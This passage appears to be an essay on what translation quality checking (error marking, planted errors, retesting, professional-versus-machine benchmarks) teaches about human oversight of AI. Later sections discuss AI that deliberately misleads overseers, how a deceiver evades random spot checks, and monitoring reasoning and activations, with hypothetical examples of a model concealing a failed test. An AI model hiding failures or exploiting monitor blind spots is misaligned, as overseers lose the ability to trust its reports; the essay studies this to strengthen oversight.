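When two checkers disagree about a translation's quality, a record of the errors each one found can help explain why. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used system for recording these errors. Checkers mark each error in the text, give it a type, such as omission or grammar, and rate how serious it is. A formula then turns the marks into a score, with lower scores being better. For example, if a major error adds five points and a minor one adds one, a leaflet with a missing fever warning (major) and a misplaced comma (minor) scores six.

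Some professional exams use similar distinctions. *On the correctness of machine translation* notes that the certification systems for translators in Canada and Finland separate translation errors from language errors and consider their severity.

Checkers who use the formula can still notice different errors. When the Commission's service introduced a tool that counted penalty points, only five of its language departments found it useful. Strandvik reports a common objection that the tool made an objective calculation from errors people had identified subjectively. Training checkers on the same examples should help. The graders in the Seattle hospital study trained this way before they began.

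Severity also depends on how people will use the text. The Commission used to classify an error as serious if it changed the meaning. It now asks whether the error seriously impairs the text's usability. A wrong date may not matter deep in a long report, but it does if it is the date a law takes effect.

Marking every error takes longer than giving a single grade, and the buyer or the translation company has to pay for that time. To save money, they might keep the scores but have fewer people produce them, which would hide disagreements between checkers. Oversight researchers could mark errors in AI answers in a similar way, with categories such as invented evidence or a missing condition. They would need at least two people to mark some of the same answers, to see how much the markers agree.

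### Exams, retesting and unaided practice

The UN's translators pass a competitive exam and then have two years of training. Candidates for contract work take a similar test. ISO 17100 requires companies to record how staff maintain their skills, but the record can consist of training courses, so it doesn't show that they can still find errors.

Australia's certification body for translators and interpreters, including those who work in courts, asks members to renew every three years by showing that they have kept working and training. The US military instead retests its linguists, generally every year, and their extra language pay depends on the results. The military test covers reading and listening, so someone could pass it and still be poor at comparing a translation with its source.

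The military pays for its own tests because it employs the people who take them. A freelance translator usually has to give up paid work to prepare for an exam, and agencies that choose the cheapest post-editor won't reward the effort. Retesting is therefore easier to sustain when an employer, court or hospital requires it of everyone who bids for the work.

Translator training follows similar reasoning. In Yamada's 15-week course, only two or three sessions were about post-editing, and the final assignment asked students to translate two passages from scratch before correcting the machine's versions. Yamada argues that post-editing fluent machine output takes almost the same skill as translating. The earlier finding that ordinary translation training improved trainees' post-editing supports this, but it doesn't show how much unaided practice a working professional needs to stay competent.

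People often learn revision on the job. *Empirical studies of revision* (Mossop, 2007) lists trial and error, workshops and working under an experienced reviser as the usual ways to learn it. When a service cuts revision of junior translators' work to save money, those translators lose the lessons that would have made them good revisers.

### Planted errors

Checkers rarely find out what they missed. But if someone secretly inserts errors into the text, it is easy to count how many the checkers catch. *QE4PE* inserted 13 critical errors into machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The editors were professionals who could see both the source and the translation. Those without highlighting software caught 44% of the inserted errors, and those with it caught 60% to 63%.

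Six editors worked without highlights, three in each language. Their results for individual errors varied enormously:

| Planted error | Editors who caught it, out of six |
|---|---|
| Added content | 6 |
| "No significant differences" changed to "significant differences" | 3 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 |
| A wrong acronym, in a passage with two | 0 |

One kind of software highlighted every planted error in both languages, but editors changed only 60% of them. Some complained that the highlights often marked correct text. Most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the groups with highlights caught more errors than the groups without them.

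Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain:

estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors caught

If a reviser catches 44% of the planted errors in a batch of hospital letters and also finds 11 real ones, the batch probably contained about 11 / 0.44 = 25 real errors, so about 14 remain. This estimate is sound only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. If *QE4PE* had planted only errors that added content, the editors would have seemed to catch every error.

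The experiment doesn't show whether planted errors keep people alert, because it had no comparison group working on texts without them. To test that, a service could tell half its revisers to expect planted errors and compare how many real errors each half misses over several months. People might become more careful, or they might learn to look only for the kinds of errors the service usually plants.

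Planting errors to test revisers takes a modest amount of work, but it is awkward. A bilingual has to write convincing errors, and someone must remove any that the reviser misses, since a planted wrong dose could harm a patient as easily as a real one. Using copies that nobody will send out is safer. Clients never see this work, so a company under price pressure could drop it without their noticing. A large buyer could avoid that by planting errors itself in the machine drafts it sends to contractors for post-editing.

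### Proposals for AI oversight

These practices suggest several ways to keep people able to check AI output. Most of the proposals are inferences from translation:

| Proposal | Who might pay | Tried with AI, or an inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Have more than one person judge the same output | The developer | Tried: combining several judges' votes improved accuracy in debate experiments |
| Plant errors to measure how well people check | The developer or a large customer | Tried with people checking machine translations |
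| Plant errors to keep people alert | The same | Inference |
| Retest checkers regularly | Employers, or customers who require it | Inference |
| Pay checkers to do some work without AI | Employers, or a regulator that requires it | Inference |
| Keep a reserve of experts with its own budget | Government or an industry levy | Inference |

Competition threatens unaided practice more than it threatens the other proposals. Suppose a company's programmers review code written by AI, but spend one day in ten writing code themselves. They review 10% less, so each review costs about 11% more (1 / 0.9). A competitor that skips the practice can charge less, and its reviews may be just as good for the first few years. The practice is likely to survive only if customers or regulators require it from every company.

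They would first want evidence that it works. A company could give a random half of its reviewers the unaided day, then after a year or two have everyone review the same code with known errors. If both groups found equally many errors, the extra 11% would be hard to justify. Regular retesting would provide much of the same information and also identify reviewers who need more practice. The tests would have to measure how well people find errors in AI output, since a test of general programming knowledge could have the same weakness as the military's language test.

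The Commission's translation service is a partial model for a reserve. Public money pays its staff, so their jobs don't depend on winning each contract. They check contractors' work but also produce most of the service's official translations, which keeps them in practice at no extra cost. But a separate budget isn't necessarily stable. The service's staff fell by 2.5% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of pages going through eTranslation rose by about 16%.

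Experts held in reserve to oversee AI would find it harder to maintain their skills if AI did nearly all the ordinary work in their field. They could spend part of their time solving problems without AI and part auditing random samples of AI output, including output that other reviewers had approved. They could also write the planted errors and retests for everyone else. Their funders would have to avoid judging them by how many outputs they process, because that would give the experts the same reason to hurry as the Commission's evaluators.

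## Where the comparison with superhuman AI fails

Planting errors, retesting checkers and auditing random samples all require somebody who can recognise a mistake. A bilingual person can do this for translation, but there may be nobody who can do it for *superhuman* AI, meaning AI that does a task better than any person can. Like most of the other differences between the two cases, this one makes translation easier to oversee, so a method that works for translation may still fail for superhuman AI.

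### Bilinguals can settle disputes afterwards

If two people disagree about whether a Spanish leaflet told patients to stop taking their tablets, someone who reads Spanish can quickly settle it. In Christiano's Klingon example, nobody is bilingual, so there is no way to find out whether a method of supervision has worked.

The best reply is to keep bilinguals out of an experiment until the end, as in sandwiching. The monolingual participants then have no more help than Christiano's English speakers would. But this tests a method only on problems that some people can solve, and developers would have to assume that the method still works on problems that nobody can solve.

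Varying the difficulty of the texts would partly test that assumption. Suppose a checking tool closes 60% of the gap between monolingual users and bilinguals on shopping lists, 45% on medical letters and 20% on contracts. There would then be little reason to expect much from it on texts too hard for the bilinguals. If it closed about 60% of the gap on all three, there would be some reason for optimism, though the pattern might not hold on texts too hard for any human.

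Bilinguals make mistakes too. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the professional translations that the WMT competition used as references between 2022 and 2024. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the segments, depending on the year and the languages. One bilingual's translation is therefore a poor standard for judging other translations, but other bilinguals can at least find its errors.

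### Translation systems have no known aim of deceiving anyone

As far as anyone knows, a translation system that changes "I" to "we" in an asylum statement isn't trying to harm the applicant. Alignment researchers also worry about AI that misleads its overseers on purpose. Human interpreters are a closer match for such AI because they can have their own motives.

In October 2026, Italian police detained a 37-year-old interpreter from Bangladesh who worked for the commission that hears asylum claims in Siracusa, Sicily. According to SiracusaOggi.it's *Falsificava i verbali dei richiedenti asilo politico* (2026), investigators allege that he deliberately mistranslated interviews to the applicants' disadvantage. They say he altered both the officials' questions and the applicants' answers, left out things applicants had said, and attributed statements to them they had never made. Islam (2026),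 reporting for the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com, adds that he had allegedly done this for a long time.

He is under house arrest and faces charges of falsifying public records. These are allegations, and SiracusaOggi.it doesn't give a motive or explain how investigators became suspicious. It reports that the official conducting the interviews was unaware of the mistranslation. Although the commission had a bilingual person in the room, it needed another to check the translation.

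Deliberate errors can be harder to find than accidental ones. The accidental change from "I" to "we" contradicted the Afghan refugee's interviews, but a dishonest interpreter who controls both the questions and the answers can keep them consistent. A dishonest interpreter can also change only the answers that matter. Suppose an interview has 100 answers and a second interpreter checks 10 at random. If the first interpreter carelessly got 20 wrong, the check has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the first interpreter changed only the answer that decides the case, the chance of finding it is 10%.

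Recording every interview would let the second interpreter concentrate on the decisive answers, and a dishonest interpreter could never be sure of escaping a later check.

Researchers can still learn something about deception from translation. Training on people's approval can make a system's errors more convincing even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers could also create deliberate deception by telling a language model to write translations that are wrong in one important way but pass a particular checking tool. They could then count how many of these translations monolingual users accept. The planted errors in earlier experiments on checking tools are a step towards this, but a real adversary would pick errors that the tools tend to miss.

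This difference may also shrink. Many people now translate with general-purpose language models, the same systems whose motives safety researchers are trying to understand.

### A translation has a fixed source text

Translation is again the easier case, because a checker can compare it with an original. A bilingual checking the Seattle hospital page can go through it line by line against the English, find the missing instruction about medicines, and know when the job is done. A plan to shorten a hospital's waiting lists has no original, so a reviewer could approve every step and still not notice that the plan leaves out who will staff the new evening clinic. Research is open-ended in the same way.

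*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a fixed source can help. It contains 3,456 texts, images and recordings in 109 languages that leading systems translate badly. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although the sentence makes clear that they are men.

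Each example comes with a correct human translation and at least one *verification rule*, which describes a specific mistake to look for. Here, the rule is that the translation shouldn't use "sestra" or a similar feminine word. Someone who couldn't translate the sentence can still apply the rule, and so can a language model that would have made the mistake. But the person who wrote the rule knew both languages and had already seen the systems fail. For a plan that no human could have devised, there might be no one who knows which mistakes to describe.

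The difference between translation and other AI tasks is only one of degree, however. A source text can be ambiguous, and what counts as a good translation depends partly on who will read it. Some other AI tasks also have something fixed to check against. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and a person can check a summary of a contract against the contract. Findings about translation are more likely to carry over to tasks like these than to business strategy.

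### Several systems can translate the same text

A parent can put a clinic's letter through two translation systems and ask the clinic about any differences. This makes translation easier to oversee, provided the systems make different mistakes. In the nurse example they make the same mistake, so comparing them would wrongly reassure the user. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because it includes only examples that at least eight of ten automatic translations get wrong. But the shared mistake is consistent with evidence that language models often make the same errors, as expected when they learn from much of the same text.

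If one AI system were far ahead of the rest, overseers could compare it only with weaker systems. When the two disagreed, they couldn't tell whether the stronger system had made a mistake or the weaker one had missed something.

This problem exists in translation too, so researchers can study it. They could show monolingual users conflicting translations from a strong and a weak system, ask them which to believe, and have bilinguals grade the choices. Users who always chose the strong system's translation might score well, but they would accept every mistake that only the strong system made.

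### Some mistakes come to light in time

People can discover translation errors quickly. The Israeli police discovered their mistake within hours, by questioning the man they had arrested, and a tourist who orders the wrong dish finds out even sooner. Many translation errors are small enough to correct, and people who discover them can become more careful. In Christiano's business plan example, however, the money is gone by the time the plan fails, and a more powerful system could do irreversible damage.

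The danger also depends on how much a system does before anyone notices a fault:

decisions before the first warning = decisions per day × days until an error shows

If it takes 30 days to hear about errors, a clinic that sends 20 translated letters a day will have sent 600 by then, while an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will have made 300,000.

But feedback on translation is less reliable than these examples suggest, and in cases such as refugee vetting it may never come. By contrast, some AI errors show up immediately, as when a program crashes. Feedback on translation can be fast, slow or missing, so researchers could use translation to study how quickly overseers learn in each case.

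### Overseers of AI can usually read the evidence

Translation is in one respect harder to oversee than superhuman AI, because a monolingual user can't read the source at all. Someone who doesn't understand a physics problem can still read an AI's explanation in English, ask for a simpler one and look up the terms. A method of oversight that fails for translation might therefore work for an AI system that gives explanations in the overseer's language.

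This advantage is easy to overestimate, since people who can read an explanation may still be convinced by a wrong one. And like Christiano's Klingon model, an AI system may have learned things for which it has no explanation that an overseer could check.

### Do machines now translate better than professionals?

The comparison would be closer if translation systems had become superhuman. WMT's annotators also grade professional translations of the same texts, which gives some evidence of whether they have. By Kim and colleagues' count, the professional translation came first in five of six contests in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second of 15 from Japanese into Chinese and eighth of 15 from English into Spanish. Two professional translations from English into German came sixth and ninth of 19.

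In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues compared machine translation systems with professional translations in 15 language pairs. At least one system ranked above the professional in nine pairs. The professional came first alone in five, and tied for first with two systems in the remaining pair, English into Korean. This table shows some of the results, with scores out of 100. Agreement is the correlation between different annotators' scores, where 1 is perfect.

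| English into | Professional | Best system | System's lead | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 | 0.69 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 | 0.53 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 | 0.28 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 | 0.64 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 | One annotator |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 | 0.23 |
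| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 | 0.36 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in every row except Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 was best, and Chinese, where Algharb was best. These systems are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

A system can beat a WMT reference without beating the best human translators. Kocmi and colleagues note that these reference translations may get less revision than a sworn translation or a published novel. Some may be poor. The professional Chinese-to-English translation came 12th of 16 in 2023, at a time when professionals still won all the other contests that Kim and colleagues counted. From Japanese into Chinese, the professional translation came second in 2024 but first in 2025, on different texts.

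Apart from Japanese, the annotators agreed least with each other on the two languages where the systems had their largest leads in the table. In Maasai, a language of Kenya, Gemini outscored the professional translator by 9.8 points to 9.6. With scores that low, either both translations were nearly useless or something was wrong with the grading.

Even where the systems are clearly better, they aren't superhuman in the sense that worried Christiano. The annotators who ranked Gemini above a professional could read both texts and mark the errors in each. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced, but Zouhar and colleagues argue that judging an excellent translation often takes as much skill as writing one.

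Better systems also make oversight harder to measure. The gap-recovered measure treats expert performance as the upper limit. Suppose a monolingual person with a dictionary would score 60 for a Czech translation, compared with 84.5 for the professional and 88.7 for Gemini. If that person submitted Gemini's version without checking it, they would recover (88.7 − 60) / (84.5 − 60), or 117%, of the gap between their own work and the professional's. Experimenters who use the strongest systems therefore need to measure whether people catch the system's remaining errors, since they can no longer tell this from the quality of the final translation.

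### What bilingual judges can still tell apart

A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator checked the official WMT grades for Serbian by marking 40 documents again, in nine versions each. The official annotators had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised several systems for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for these passages ranged from 10 to 90.

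Gemini still scored clearly higher than the professional in the second grading. But the researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording, kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the professional translation and 3.5% of Gemini's. GemTrans, a middle-ranked system, had the most, at 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors. Counting errors alone would not measure this kind of quality. A translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice, which Kocmi and colleagues suspect is one reason why fiction got the highest scores of any type of text.

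People can also catch mistakes that scoring software misses. Kim and colleagues damaged good translations in seven ways, such as adding a sentence, reversing a negation or replacing one artist's name with Pablo Picasso's. Native speakers of the target language, who could see the source, preferred the undamaged version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties, though most of the damage was probably obvious.

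The researchers then used the damaged versions as references for scoring other translations. In 23% of cases, MetricX scored a translation higher against a reference with the wrong name than against the correct reference. xCOMET did so in 27% of cases. When metrics ranked nine systems, wrong names in the references reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

People also evaluate the systems in the 2026 competition (WMT, 2026). Zouhar and colleagues report the scores for translations of one English sentence from the competition, apparently about a racehorse that had been "travelling beautifully". In Google Translate's Czech version, the horse goes on a journey. Human graders gave that version 70%, the professional translator's 90% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 100%, but an automatic metric ranked Google's first. Zouhar and colleagues use the example to show how little such scores explain, since most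 of the errors that graders marked were matters of taste.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic judge's rankings for the same competition. Human translations made by post-editing had an average rank of 1.3, better than any system, while those that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Post-editing may really have produced the best translations, or the judge may give higher scores to wording close to the source, which post-edited machine translation tends to keep. We can't tell which without human grades, so this result isn't evidence that machines now translate better than people.

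### Reading a model's reasoning in translation

Sometimes the overseer of an AI system is literally a monolingual user of machine translation. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. A multilingual model can write some of that reasoning in a language the overseer can't read, so the overseer has to depend on an inbound translation. If the model writes "I shouldn't mention that the test failed" and the translation drops the negation, the overseer will think the model meant to disclose the failure.

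Since people can read the original language, the usual precautions apply. Developers can have bilinguals check a random sample, including passages that looked harmless in translation. They can also use a different company's model as the translator, because the model under suspicion can't be relied on to translate its own reasoning, just as the Siracusa interpreter couldn't be relied on to check his own interviews.

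Even a perfect translation shows only what the model wrote, which may not explain why it acted as it did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the general mistake as treating words that training has attached to a process as a report on that process. The paper compares this to findings in psychology that people's explanations of their own behaviour can differ from its causes.

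The overseer can miss a bad plan because the model didn't write it down or because the translation lost it. Suppose a model's written reasoning mentions 60% of its bad plans, and the translation preserves 90% of those mentions. The overseer could then notice at most 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the plans. Perfect translation would raise this only to 60%.

A model could also develop a shorthand that no person has ever used. Developers would then have plenty of text in it but no bilinguals, as in the Klingon example.

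### Putting internal states into English

Researchers already face a version of the Klingon problem with a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, because nobody can read them the way a bilingual reads Spanish. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English.

A *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, works more like back-translation:

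1. One language model, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation into an English description.
2. A second model, the *reconstructor*, turns the description back into an activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original.

If *h* is the activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training minimises the difference between R(V(*h*)) and *h*, which doesn't require the English V(*h*) to be true.

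Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for lemon cake" whenever a model was about to hide a failed test. If the reconstructor learned to link that phrase to the activation, it would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the human reader would be completely misled. Somers found the same weakness in back-translation, where "tit for tat" came back intact from a meaningless Portuguese translation.

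There is some evidence that this happens in a milder form. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, were better than the descriptions at sorting those activations into categories. The descriptions identified activations very well but were a worse source of information about what the activations contained.

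However, the descriptions aren't just a private code between two models. The same paper cites work by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could still use descriptions from another model's verbaliser, though performance fell by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. If the descriptions had been purely a private code, they should hardly have worked at all with another model's reconstructor. But Anurin also found that the descriptions mostly summarised the text the model was reading and relied heavily on invented quotations from it.

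*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises a similar result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who tested the method on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The descriptions were readable and informative, but they contained false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training didn't make such claims less frequent. Researchers could find these errors by reading the text themselves. They have no comparable text for checking claims about what the model intends to do, so those claims could be wrong more often without anyone knowing.

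Omissions are a problem here too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots, meaning particular concepts they fail to report even when the activations contain them. If an overseer asks an oracle whether a model is thinking about deception and gets a "no", the concept may be absent from the activations, or the oracle may have a blind spot for it.

The oracle's stated confidence doesn't help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research in which language models' written confidence gave almost no information about whether their answers were right, although a simple classifier could predict correctness from the models' activations. The paper reports the same problem in some activation oracles. An overseer might therefore get a better warning from separate software than from asking the oracle how sure it is, much as a monolingual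 user might get one from quality estimation.

It is also unclear which model should translate. Models tend to explain their own activations better than other models can, and some researchers take this as a sign that models have special access to their own thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that a model already works with its own activations, while another model must first learn how those activations correspond to its own. Either way, the best translator may be a copy of the model under suspicion. *Activation Oracles* notes that earlier researchers have also used one model to interpret another's activations, so developers could use a different model and accept some loss of accuracy.

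Researchers have partial substitutes for a bilingual. They can compare descriptions with the model's input text or with the results of linear probes. They could also plant a fact in a model by training and see whether an oracle reports it, much as translation researchers plant errors to test revisers. An oracle that missed most of the planted facts would be unreliable, but even one that found them all might miss a plan that developed without being planted, since researchers can only plant things they have already thought of.
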